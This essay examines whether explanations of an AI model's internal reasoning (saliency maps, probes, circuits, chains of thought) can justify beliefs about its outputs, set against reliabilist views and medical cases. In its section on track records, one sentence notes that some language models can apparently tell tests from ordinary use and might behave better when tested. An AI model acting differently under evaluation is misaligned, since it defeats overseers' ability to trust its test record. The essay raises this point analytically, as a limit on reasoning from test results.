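# Whether Explanations of an AI's Internal Reasoning Can Justify Beliefs About It

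## What counts as an explanation of an AI's reasoning, and what as a justified belief?

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to work out what a trained model has learned and why it produces its outputs. The field exists because nobody writes the rules of a modern AI system by hand. Engineers choose a training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers so that the model can perform its task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues, says that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Interpretability methods turn the model's numbers into something a person can read, such as a coloured image, a wiring diagram or a sentence. Epistemology, the part of philosophy that studies knowledge and belief, deals with what that person may then reasonably believe.

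### One X-ray and three beliefs

Imagine a hospital that runs its chest X-rays through an image model. For one patient, the model outputs "pneumonia". A second program then colours the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the output, and the colour falls on the lower left lung. This reassures the doctor on duty, who would have looked at the same spot.

She may now hold three beliefs that are easy to confuse: that the patient has pneumonia, that the model based that diagnosis on the lung, and that the model will classify the next patient well too. Different evidence bears on each. A laboratory test of the patient's sputum is evidence about the pneumonia but not about the model. Rerunning the model on the film with the lung blanked out would give evidence about its reasoning. To judge how well the model will classify the next patient, the doctor would want its record on similar people, with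 images from a similar machine.

One of the beliefs can also be true when another is false. Suppose the hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed, with a portable machine that leaves a small mark in the corner of the film, and the model's output depends on that mark. The patient may still have pneumonia. The model may even remain right most of the time in that hospital, since the mark and the disease tend to occur together, but its accuracy would fall sharply in a hospital with a different machine. Or, if the output does depend on the white patch in the lung but the patch is fluid from a failing heart, the account of the reasoning is true even though the diagnosis is false.

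### What a network is made of

The model receives the X-ray as a long list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. A neural network passes such a list through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the products and puts the sum through a fixed function, so its output is a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ). The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the last layer produces a score for each label. During training, a program compares the scores with the right answers on example X-rays and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Language models have the same basic structure, but their input is words turned into numbers, and they have extra components, called attention heads, that carry information from one position in the text to another.

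An activation is the list of numbers that a network holds at one point while it processes an input. Unlike the weights, activations change from patient to patient. A feature is a pattern in activations that researchers take to stand for a concept, such as "fluid in the lung". In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that the literature also uses "feature" for the fluid itself. They borrow a distinction from the philosophy of mind, calling the pattern the vehicle and the fluid its content. The distinction matters because a researcher can be right that a pattern exists and affects the output but wrong about what it stands for.

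The simplest vehicle would be a single unit. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers who inspected early language networks by hand found units that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. The more common view now is that networks spread many concepts over many units. A circuit is a part of a network that researchers think performs a particular computation. In the X-ray model, a circuit might consist of units that respond to cloudy texture, units that respond to the outline of the lung, and units that combine the two.

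Someone who has the model's file can read every weight and activation exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this person to a physicist who knows every particle and force perfectly but would still have to work out what the larger system was doing. A system is opaque when no person can follow the steps that led to its output. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* applies to machine learning an older definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the ones that bear on whether to believe the result. On that definition, a good explanation could make a network less opaque without making it any simpler. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), a paper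 on machine learning in healthcare, argues that opacity matters in medicine to the extent that it makes it harder to ensure that a model works beyond the cases it was built on, or to help doctors and machines make good decisions together.

### Six families of explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take an explanation to be an answer to a "why" question, and a good one to compress many observations into something a person could have used to predict them. An account of a network can predict its outputs and still get the steps wrong. Two pupils may both answer 102 to 17 × 6, one by adding six seventeens and the other by taking 6 × 20 and subtracting 18. Matching outputs alone is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. For this reason, Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve the term "explanatory faithfulness" for an account whose intermediate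 values closely match the network's own activations, layer by layer, over a stated range of inputs. Williams and colleagues, however, doubt that a network has one correct division into parts. Biologists describe an animal by its organs or by its cells, and neither is the only correct description of the mechanism. If the same is true of networks, several explanations could be faithful at once, each at a different level of detail.

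The methods for producing such accounts differ mainly in what they examine. Input attribution scores the parts of an input by their influence on the output, and the doctor's coloured film is a saliency map, which displays those scores as an image. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) ranks LIME among the most influential methods of this general type. LIME covers parts of an image in grey, runs the model on each altered copy and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The parts with the largest weights are the explanation. Such a map can show which part of the image influenced the output without showing what the model computed from the dots there.

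A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations without changing the network. If a probe can recover a patient's age from a middle layer of a diagnostic network, that layer contains information about age, but the diagnosis may or may not depend on it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, find the same gap in studies of human vision. Experimenters can decode the category of what a person is looking at from large parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise it.

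A sparse autoencoder is a second network used to find features directly. It approximates an activation x as a sum of entries from a dictionary, x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each entry d is a fixed pattern and nearly all the coefficients f are zero for any one input. The dictionary has more entries than x has numbers. Researchers name an entry by looking at the inputs on which it is strongly active. According to Barez and colleagues, the method worked on models with billions of weights by mid-2024. Hu and colleagues say that other dictionaries would also fit the same activity.

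Researchers who look for circuits treat the network as a graph. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of models that take in images and commands and output actions, describes the nodes as the network's components, or features within them, and the edges as the paths along which activations flow. To find the nodes that matter, researchers intervene, which means they deliberately change an activation and see how the output changes. The most common intervention is patching, in which they run the model on a healthy film, copy in one activation from the pneumonia film, and see whether the label changes. One circuit that Hu and colleagues cite consists of attention heads that pick out the indirect object of a clause, such as "Mary" to complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to".

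A verbalizer is a language model that describes another model's activations in words. Some research groups train a model to do this and others prompt an existing one; Barez and colleagues cover both approaches. The output is a plain sentence, which makes it the easiest of these explanations to read, but the verbalizer is as opaque as the model it describes.

Language models can also generate explanations of their own reasoning. A model may produce a chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering, or it may generate reasons afterwards when someone asks. This text is convenient because people can read it without examining the network's internals. But it is itself an output of the model, so they still have to establish how it relates to the model's computation.

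Not everyone would count all six as explanations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long treatment of the theory of deep learning, treats saliency maps, probes and written rationales as useful clues but reserves the term "mechanistic explanation" for causal accounts that survive intervention. Even then, an intervention can show that a component matters to an output without showing which operation the component performs, as Hu and colleagues observe.

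### When a belief is justified

The map reassured the doctor because it matched her own reading of the film. An explanation's plausibility is the degree to which it seems right to a reader, and a plausible map can persuade her whether or not it is faithful. A map that highlighted the corner of the film would have seemed absurd to her, even though it might have been faithful.

A belief is justified, or warranted, when it is reasonable to hold, not merely true or convincing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* illustrates the difference between justification and truth with the physicists of the late 1700s. They had studied Newton's arguments and had every reason to accept them, so their belief was plausibly justified, although Einstein later showed that it was false. A justified belief can also be true by luck. If a normally reliable clock has stopped at three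 and someone happens to read it at three, their belief about the time is true, and it is justified because nothing suggested a fault, but most philosophers would deny that they know the time. The same would apply to someone who believed a correct diagnosis of pneumonia from a normally reliable model that, unknown to them, had started giving that diagnosis for every case.

Alston (1985), in *Concepts of Epistemic Justification*, measures justification against the aim of having as much truth and as little falsehood as possible in a large body of beliefs. Justification comes in degrees. Speed, comfort and legal protection do not make a belief more justified in this sense, however much they matter to a hospital.

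A belief can also lose its justification, and information that removes it is called a defeater. In an example from the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Defeaters* (2021), a label justifies the belief that a bowl holds sugar until the coffee tastes of salt. The salty taste is a rebutting defeater, because it gives a reason to think the belief false. An undercutting defeater removes the support for a belief without giving a reason to think it false. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*, a visitor to a factory sees widgets that look red, and the superintendent mentions that red lamps are shining on them. The widgets may still be red, but their looking red is no longer a reason to think so. For the doctor, a better scan showing no pneumonia would rebut the belief that the patient has it. Learning that the output "pneumonia"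 depends on the mark in the corner would undercut that belief. The patient may well be ill, but the output now gives the doctor no more reason to think so than the mark does.

Much of what interpretability finds bears on belief in this indirect way. Philosophers use the term "higher-order evidence" for evidence about the quality of someone's reasoning, as distinct from evidence about the question itself. *Higher-Order Evidence* (Horowitz 2022) presents the standard case. Aisha, a pilot, works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Then she notices that she is at an altitude where thin air impairs pilots' reasoning while they still feel clear-headed, and where they get such calculations right only half the time. The altitude is not direct evidence about the fuel, but many epistemologists hold that it should affect how much she trusts her conclusion. The coloured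 film bears on the patient's lungs in a similar way, except that the reasoning in question is not the doctor's own.

Suppose the doctor believes the diagnosis and a colleague asks her to defend it. Alston warned against confusing being justified with the activity of justifying. Someone who sees milk on the table is justified in believing it is there, even if she hasn't defended that belief to anyone, and most perceptual knowledge is like this. A court or a hospital board may have good reason to demand that the doctor show her grounds, but she may have had them before anyone asked.

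Epistemologists disagree about whether a person must have access to what justifies her belief. Internalists, in the version of the view most relevant here, say it must be available to her on reflection, and externalists deny this. The best-known externalist view, reliabilism, says a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain the process. For example, two doctors at different hospitals could have the same training, screens and test reports, while one hospital's copy of the model has an unnoticed fault. An internalist has to say that the two doctors are equally justified in believing the model's next output, while a reliabilist can say that only the doctor using the sound copy is justified.

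The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* describes cases that support opposing views of justification. The philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a completely reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he has this power and who comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour concluded that Norman's belief is not justified, so reliability is not enough for justification. Chicken-sexers, on the other hand, reliably sort male from female chicks with no idea how they do it. Their case has convinced some philosophers that a person can know something without being justified in believing it, which would make justification less important to knowledge than BonJour supposed.

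Unlike Norman, who has no evidence of his own reliability, the doctor can look up how the model did on past patients. An internalist could therefore accept her belief in the diagnosis based on that record, without any account of the model's inner workings. So the dispute over whether an AI's reasoning needs explaining is not just a version of the one between internalists and externalists. Even computational reliabilism, the externalist view developed for algorithms, requires indicators that an algorithm is reliable.

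### How the dispute is laid out

Beisbart (2026), in the October 2026 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, treats AI both as something to know about and as something to learn from. The first topic includes what opacity is, where it comes from, what people gain by reducing it, how they can reduce it, and how much success to expect. The second includes what justifies a belief that someone takes from an AI output and what it means to trust such a system. Beisbart separately discusses whether AI can also help people understand the world, beyond knowing facts about it.

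Beisbart's opening example is AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. It has predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and comparisons with data indicate that a high fraction are highly accurate. Beisbart thinks it fair to say that this record justifies people in believing the model's next prediction, or at least in treating it as an excellent approximation. This justification rests on past success and doesn't require an explanation of how the model works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi liken this sort of belief to belief in an oracle, whose claims people can accept only for external reasons, such as its past accuracy. They think interpretability researchers should want to believe a model's claim because of the content of the explanation they find inside the model.

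This disagreement raises three questions. The first is whether an explanation of how a model reached its conclusion gives any support to that conclusion, or whether a good track record would be enough without it. If explanations do matter, the second question is how to check them, since a plausible one may be false. The available checks rely on further instruments, such as probes, interventions and sometimes other language models, and a sceptic can ask of each what the doctor might have asked of the X-ray model. The third question is therefore whether the checking can stop, or whether every reason for trusting an explanation needs another reason behind it, which philosophers call a regress.

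## Must we understand how an AI reasons before we may believe it?

In early 2020, Peter Richardson and his colleagues used BenevolentAI, a system that searches research papers and biomedical data, to look for existing drugs that might help people with COVID-19. It picked out baricitinib, a treatment for rheumatoid arthritis. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, asks what would justify the team's belief in that result. On one view, somebody has to show how the system arrived at it. On the rival view, the system has to be reliable, which people can establish without following its steps.

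### Being shown the path

Durán calls the demand to see the steps "transparency" and defines it in two parts. A person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if (a) someone shows, directly or indirectly, the path through the algorithm that led to the output, and (b) the person has reasons to believe that this was the path. BenevolentAI comes close to meeting both conditions because it contains a knowledge graph, a map of known links between drugs, genes and diseases. The graph shows that baricitinib inhibits AAK1, a protein involved in the virus's entry into cells, and also binds to the protein GAK, an effect linked to lower infectiousness in certain viruses. Some competing drugs inhibit only AAK1.

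A neural network contains no such map, so people who want transparency turn to tools like LIME. If a model's output is "flu", LIME might list sneezing and headache as counting towards it and the absence of fatigue as counting against it. The list satisfies part (b) only if there is evidence that the output depended on those symptoms. Even then, the definition seems incomplete, because anyone who defends transparency presumably also wants the path to be a good one. A doctor who learned, on good evidence, that the pneumonia model relied on the mark in the corner of the film would satisfy both parts, even though the discovery would undercut the diagnosis.

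The demand grew out of a worry about computer simulations. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, argued that philosophers had nearly always treated science as something people do, and that computers were pushing people away from the centre of it. People therefore have to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities, a problem he called the "anthropocentric predicament". He called a process essentially opaque to someone if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all of its epistemically relevant elements. Most simulations are like this, because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce in practice.

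*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) distinguishes two reasons a person may not know the steps of a computation. They may have no access to the steps, or they may have access but be unable to check them all in a finite time. Someone who understands a computer's circuits could justify every step of a program that prints "hello world", but not every step of a climate simulation. Durán and Formanek conclude that justified belief does not require checking every step, because if it did, people would not be justified in believing most results in computational science.

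Neural networks have a further problem beyond the length of their calculations. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, points out that people write a simulation's equations and choose its numerical methods. They can defend those principles even if they never check each calculation, and in theory they could do the calculations by hand. But nobody chose the general rules that a network's weights carry out, if there are any. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning doesn't come from limits in people's skills, practices or nature. If so, better training would not remove it.

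### Reliability without looking inside

Durán and Formanek's alternative, computational reliabilism, is a version of the reliabilism that the philosopher Alvin Goldman developed for beliefs in general. It holds that a person's belief is justified if it results from a reliable computer simulation. Goldman illustrates reliabilism with an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, but a lucky good cup from a bad machine does not.

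In Goldman's version, the process only has to be reliable, and nobody has to show that it is. Durán and Formanek thought this left out most of what scientists do, since they put a lot of work into testing their simulations. So they also required researchers who rely on a test of reliability to be able to give reasons for trusting that test. They admit they can't say where the resulting chain of tests ends.

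The 2025 version extends the view to machine learning and sorts the evidence for reliability into three types of what Durán calls reliability indicators. One type is technical performance, which includes accuracy, error rates, data handling and how well a system works when conditions change. AlphaFold 2, the protein-structure model, does very well on this measure. Beisbart recounts that the first AlphaFold won the 2018 round of a competition in which biologists compare such models every two years, and that AlphaFold 2's performance in 2020 was widely seen as a breakthrough. Later checks of its predictions against data also count towards technical performance.

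Another heading is scientific practice, which covers how far a system incorporates the concepts, theories and expertise of its field. Biologists and chemists worked on AlphaFold. Durán says such experts may have had little idea how programmers implemented its key features. They could still say what a sensible prediction would look like and notice a bad one.

The remaining heading is social and covers how scientists and the public debate a system, try to replicate its results, and accept or reject them. For AlphaFold 2, this would include biologists who measure a protein themselves and publish any mismatch. The baricitinib result went through a similar debate. Favalli and colleagues warned that the drug could weaken patients' defences against other viruses, and Richardson's team accepted limits on when to use it. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026)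 extends the approach to teams of people and machines. It treats complementarity, where a team does better than either the person or the AI alone, as one more indicator that the team's outputs are reliable.

Durán's test case is a network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 ID photos to sort faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, which Durán reads as being right about 95 per cent of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48 per cent. They took this as evidence that the original result was not due to overfitting, where a network merely memorises its examples. Durán denies that the network justifies believing that a person is a criminal. Its categories had no connection to law, psychology or research on the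 causes of crime.

That verdict is surely right, but it raises a problem for the view that reliability is enough for justification. If "reliable" means that most outputs are true, the 95 per cent counts in the network's favour, and the missing theory matters only because it makes future errors more likely. If the missing theory removes the justification regardless of the error rate, then justification requires something besides reliability. Durán also concedes in a footnote that a supporter of explanation could have criticised the network by showing that it ignored scientifically relevant features. If its output turned out to depend on the curve of the mouth, for example, a reader might suspect that it had learned to tell smiling people from unsmiling ones.

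### Aspirin, telescopes and birdwatchers

The best-known argument for doing without explanations is that people already do. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still not certain why lithium stabilises mood. A persuasive account of a mechanism can also do harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from patients with breast cancer, on the theory that this would prevent the cancer from returning, but clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* reports that several authors think it may be a "lethal prejudice" to put interpretability ahead of accuracy in medicine, though the paper itself defends interpretability.

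The history of instruments also seems to suggest that we need not understand how an AI reasons before believing it. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who replied to a complaint that machine learning had become alchemy by saying that the telescope came before the theory of optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. Cappelen and Dever side with the complaint, but they point out that anyone who looks "under the hood" of a person finds brain tissue, so the human mind is in that sense a black box too. Crooked Timber (2026), an academic blog, adds that people have long studied natural and psychological processes whose beginning and end they could see but whose middle they could not.

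Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, borrow an example about birdwatchers. A novice and an expert see a bird land on a branch, and both believe, correctly, that it is a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing. The expert can't describe how she recognised the bird, but her process is reliable, so on a reliabilist view her belief is justified and the novice's isn't. Smart and colleagues think a network trained on millions of photos of birds is in the expert's position. Some philosophers still demand more than reliability. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) defends the internalist standard against reliabilism.

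Duede accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on neural networks, but thinks these comparisons don't explain why. Some instruments work because a physical process connects them to the world. In a Geiger counter, radiation knocks an electron loose in a gas, that electron frees others, and the device detects the resulting charge. Early astronomers couldn't explain their lenses, but light passed through them the same way every night, and the astronomers could find out by trial when the telescope worked. Aspirin also acts on the body whether or not anyone has a theory of it. In a neural network, physics ensures that the chip carries out the calculation, but not that the calculation is a good way to diagnose pneumonia.

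Other instruments, such as simulations, follow procedures that people already have grounds to trust, but nobody has such grounds for a procedure that a network learned by itself.

According to Duede, the comparison with experts fails because an expert's authority depends on reasons that someone can examine. A physicist may believe a theorem because a respected mathematician says it is true. But the mathematician's reputation is only evidence that there is a good proof, and another mathematician could read that proof. Even if a network has reasons for its outputs, nobody can read them. Saliency maps don't solve the problem, because they estimate how the output would change if the input changed slightly, and scientists don't learn a colleague's reasons by estimating how she would have answered a different question.

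This part of the argument fits mathematicians better than birdwatchers. An expert birdwatcher has no proof that a colleague could check, and people believe her mostly because she has been right before. Duede's remarks on interpretability are also dated. In 2022, Duede could say that the available methods explained individual outputs and did not even aim to find a network's general rules. Research on circuits does aim to find them, but so far it has succeeded only for narrow tasks. Duede's claim that our reasons for trusting telescopes or mathematicians don't automatically carry over to a network still holds. The network's own record has to justify relying on it, with whatever help explanation can give.

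### Who can answer for the result?

Scientists who publish a result vouch for it to other scientists, and the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen thinks opaque AI makes that impossible. On her view, science depends on trust between researchers, and that trust is rational only if someone can take responsibility for the choices behind a result. Suppose an astronomer uses an opaque network to sort a million galaxies. If nobody can describe the basis of the categories and explain why the network put a particular galaxy in one of them, Koskinen would say other astronomers have no rational grounds for trusting the classification.

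In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) replies that human classifiers would fail the same test. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan might point to the plaques in one region, mention that she trained on thousands of scans, and add that her earlier diagnoses were highly accurate. These are strong reasons to believe her, even though her mind is opaque too, and neither she nor anyone else can be sure that nothing else influenced her. Peters argues that if opacity ruled out trust, no scientist could trust any other, which is absurd. If the radiologist's three reasons are enough, much the same reasons could support an opaque model's diagnosis, with an explanation tool highlighting the plaques.

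Koskinen denies that the cases are alike. She regards the tool's output as an after-the-fact rationalisation, which researchers can't use to check whether the classifications were acceptable. Peters answers that the radiologist's account may be a rationalisation too, and that developers can at least test the tool's output. They can cover the highlighted features and see whether the model's performance drops, or compare the results of several tools.

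They also disagree about blame. Peters worries that on Koskinen's view, a developer could disclaim responsibility for a system just by saying it was opaque. Koskinen says developers remain morally, and in some cases legally, responsible for building tools they can't answer for. Peters thinks this is too little, because developers choose the training data, tests and corrections, and so are also responsible for the quality of the system's reasoning. He suggests that trust and responsibility come in degrees.

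Peters has the stronger argument about human minds, but his position is further from pure reliabilism than it seems. He says he never claimed that verified reliability was enough. He wants accurate models that AI experts validate, scientists help design, and developers keep monitoring. He also wants explanations that are "sufficiently faithful" to the model's processing. So he and Koskinen both require some account of how the model works, but they disagree about how complete it must be. Peters leaves that decision to scientists and developers, and expects the answer to vary with the stakes.

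### Where a track record runs out

A track record justifies a belief about the next case only if the past cases are relevantly like it. Even then, the record may be weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on n independent test cases. If its true error rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 0.05 when p ≈ 3/n. Three hundred cases without a mistake are therefore compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with an error rate of about 1 per cent. A model with that error rate would make about a thousand errors a year if it read a hundred thousand X-rays annually.

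A reliable method can also fail on new kinds of input. Smart and colleagues give the example of dragonflies, which find water by the polarised light it reflects. This method was reliable until there were pools of oil, which polarises light even more strongly, so dragonflies land in it and get stuck. Duede describes a similar weakness in neural networks. Training can produce many models that get the same score on the test data but behave very differently in use, and the score gives no reason to prefer one to another. In many fields, each kind of unusual case is also rare but together they are common, so even a large test set will miss most kinds.

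Durán accepts that a system may be reliable only locally, and cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. Watson had some success in the United States, though reports suggest that people exaggerated this success. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the best judgment of local doctors.

It can also be unclear which past cases to count, a difficulty philosophers call the reference class problem. Suppose the pneumonia model is right on 97 per cent of 900 X-rays of patients who could stand, and on 70 per cent of 100 X-rays of patients in bed. Overall it is right 94.3 per cent of the time. For a patient in bed, 70 per cent is clearly the better guide. But if she is also over eighty and has a pacemaker, the record might include only three such people. Getting plenty of data therefore means counting patients who may be unlike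 her. Duede rejects the broadest possible class, all uses of deep learning in science, partly because nobody knows how many failed models researchers have thrown away.

The problem is much harder for chatbots, which answer questions on almost anything. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) observes that deferring to them is difficult to justify because their failures are uneven and depend on context. A user who knows that a chatbot has a good record in contract law learns little about its reliability on drug doses. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concluded that general-purpose systems are used so widely that nobody can foresee and track every problem of this kind. Tests can also be a misleading reference class. There is evidence that some language models can distinguish a test from ordinary use, and if a model behaved better in tests, its record there would not apply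 elsewhere.

A model can't build up a record on questions whose answers nobody can check. Biologists can check AlphaFold 2 by measuring the structures of some proteins in a laboratory. COMPAS, a program used in American courts, scores how likely prisoners are to commit another crime, but Smart and colleagues note that it actually predicts whether the police will arrest them again. Its record leaves out crimes that nobody detects, and nobody finds out what a prisoner would have done if the court had released him. A reliabilist can extend a model's record from questions people can check to ones they can't only by assuming that the model handles both equally well. This is a serious limit, because people often want an AI's answer most when they have no other way to get one.

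### A good average and a prison sentence

Smart and colleagues think that most people who use machine learning are reliabilists without knowing it. They consider this a respectable position, and think many calls for explanation are misplaced if their purpose is to justify belief. But they object that a judge who lengthens a sentence because of a COMPAS score also needs a moral justification, which reliability doesn't supply.

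Smart and colleagues hold that a morally justified decision must be open to challenge, and that someone must be accountable for it. A prisoner whose risk of rearrest is scored by a program can't tell it about extenuating circumstances or give it new information that might lower his score. The score rests on statistics about groups, and even if a certain share of 10,000 similar prisoners are arrested again, that doesn't explain why this man would be. They therefore want a "wrapper" of human procedures around such systems, so that people can contest an output and hold the designers and users responsible.

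The judge's belief about the risk may still be justified, but this shows that it isn't enough to justify the sentence. The court doesn't necessarily need an account of the network, since an appeal judge could hear the case again without the score. But it is hard to contest a decision without knowing what it depended on. Cappelen and Dever imagine Lucie, whose bank rejects her mortgage application because a network gave her a credit score of 550. The bank shows her the list of about 100,000 numbers that went in and lets her watch the calculations. She still can't tell whether the problem was her income, some late card payments in her twenties, or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter, so she has nothing she can use in an appeal.

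### What an explanation could add

Suppose a hospital must choose between two pneumonia models with the same test score. If interventions showed that one depended on the lung and the other on the mark left by the portable X-ray machine, the hospital would know which was safer to use with new equipment. This explanation would add to the models' track record by helping the hospital judge which future cases the record is a guide to. Duede thinks opacity is a large part of why researchers struggle to weed out bad models that score well.

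Our understanding of an AI's reasoning might not have to be exact. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can give doctors a better working understanding of a system, make teams of doctors and AI more accurate, and help doctors justify their decisions. A reliabilist can welcome the claim about accuracy, because a trial could test it. If doctors who see a coloured map along with the diagnosis are right more often than doctors who see the diagnosis alone, the map has made the whole process more reliable. But a plausible, false map could also persuade doctors to accept a wrong diagnosis, so nobody should assume in advance that the effect will be good.

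A case that Durán takes from Rich Caruana and colleagues shows that a model can be accurate and still be dangerous to use. They studied models that predict which pneumonia patients are at high risk, and found that the models rated patients with asthma as low risk. This was statistically correct, because hospitals knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and gave these patients more intensive care, which lowered their risk. If a hospital had used the predictions to decide who could go home, it would have taken away the care that made them true. Testing the models on more past patients would not have revealed the danger, because those with asthma had received the extra care too. To find it, someone had to notice that asthma was lowering the risk score and know how hospitals treat people who have it.

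## Does a true account of the reasoning support the conclusion?

The asthma rule was a true account of how a model scored patients, and it gave doctors a reason not to act on an accurate prediction. A true account can also strengthen a conclusion or make no difference to it. It is hard to tell whether an explanation is faithful, but suppose the doctor with the X-ray has one that is. Does it give her more reason to believe that the patient has pneumonia?

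### Causes and reasons

A traveller believes that her train leaves at 9.40, and a friend correctly explains that she believes this because she read it on a station poster. The explanation gives some reason to think the train leaves at 9.40, but only because station posters are usually right about train times. If she had dreamt the time instead, her friend could explain that just as correctly, but the explanation would not support her belief. An account of what caused a belief supports it only when combined with the premise that beliefs with that kind of cause tend to be true.

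Researchers might show by intervention that a group of units in a network raised its score for pneumonia, and that the output would otherwise have been "healthy". Even if that account were completely accurate, it would give no reason to think the patient had pneumonia unless those units tended to be active when people had pneumonia. The weights alone can't show this, so the evidence has to come from medicine or from a record of past cases.

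Sometimes the account contains an argument that the reader can check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) includes the question of whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. One chatbot response answered "yes", then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. The first number is just under half of the second, so the answer is wrong by the response's own figures. If it had given Brazil's population as 300 million, the figures would have supported the "yes".

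An argument like this supports its conclusion whether or not the model used it, just as a proof is valid regardless of what first led the mathematician to believe the theorem. So a reader who checks the argument may be justified in believing the answer without knowing how the model reached it. But few outputs come with an argument a person can check, though computers can now check some that are too long for people. A model's diagnosis from an X-ray, for example, may depend on thousands of small differences in brightness, none of which is a premise that a doctor could assess.

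An account can also help by ruling out a shortcut. If the doctor suspects that the output depends on the portable machine's mark, a faithful account showing that it depends on the lung removes that reason for doubt, and the model's good record supports the diagnosis again. The account must be faithful, because a plausible but false map would reassure her even if the model was relying on the mark.

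A true account of an AI's reasoning may only suggest something to investigate. If the account shows that a network diagnoses a disease from tissue no specialist would have examined, that is a reason to study the tissue. The study, rather than the account, then justifies any new belief about the disease.

### What it is worth to rule out a shortcut

Some invented numbers make the value of ruling out a shortcut easier to see. Suppose an image classifier is right 90 per cent of the time when it uses the lesion, the damaged tissue itself, and 55 per cent of the time when it uses a scanner mark. For any given image, there is a 70 per cent chance that it uses the lesion. The probability that its answer is right is then

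0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.795.

An imperfect explanation tool now reports either "lesion" or "mark" for each image. It reports "lesion" in 80 per cent of the cases where the classifier used the lesion and in 30 per cent of the cases where the classifier used the mark. Out of 1,000 images, the classifier uses the lesion in 700 and the mark in 300, so the tool reports "lesion" for 560 of the 700 and 90 of the 300, or 650 in all. The classifier is right on 504 of the 560 and about 49.5 of the 90, or 553.5 of the 650. A report of "lesion" therefore raises the probability that the answer is right from 79.5 to about 85 per cent, while a report of "mark" lowers it to 69 per cent.

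Suppose instead that the tool reports "lesion" 80 per cent of the time whatever the classifier used. The classifier would be right in 636 of the 800 cases with that report, which is 79.5 per cent again. The report would therefore give no reason to trust the classifier more or less, however convincing its accompanying picture.

In general, the probability that the answer is right after a report r is

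0.55 + 0.35 × P(lesion | r),

where P(lesion | r) is the probability, given the report, that the classifier used the lesion. Even a perfect tool could not raise it above 90 per cent. The 0.35 is the difference in accuracy between using the lesion and using the mark, and if that were zero, a complete and faithful account of the reasoning would have no bearing on the answer. Somebody also has to find out the figures of 90 and 55 per cent, by sorting past answers according to what the classifier used and counting the mistakes.

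The calculation assumes that, given what the classifier used, the tool's report carries no further information about whether the answer is right, which may not be true. If both the tool and the classifier do best on large, obvious lesions, the answer would be somewhat more than 85 per cent likely to be right when the tool reports "lesion".

Over the whole 1,000 images, the classifier is still right on 795. Accuracy improves only if someone acts on the reports. Suppose a radiologist who is right 80 per cent of the time on any kind of image re-reads the 350 images reported as "mark" and replaces the classifier's answers with her own. She would get 280 of them right, compared with the classifier's 241.5. The total would rise to about 833, which is more than either she or the classifier would get right alone.

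### The asthma rule

The study behind the asthma case dates from the mid-1990s. About 10 per cent of pneumonia patients died. As Caruana (2017) recounted in a talk, researchers compared several methods of predicting which patients hospitals should admit and which they could send home with antibiotics. Neural networks were the most accurate. Another method produced rules that people could read, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk. This was partly because they received intensive care and partly because they tended to seek help sooner. The researchers decided that the networks were too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression, a simpler method based on a weighted sum of the patient's characteristics.

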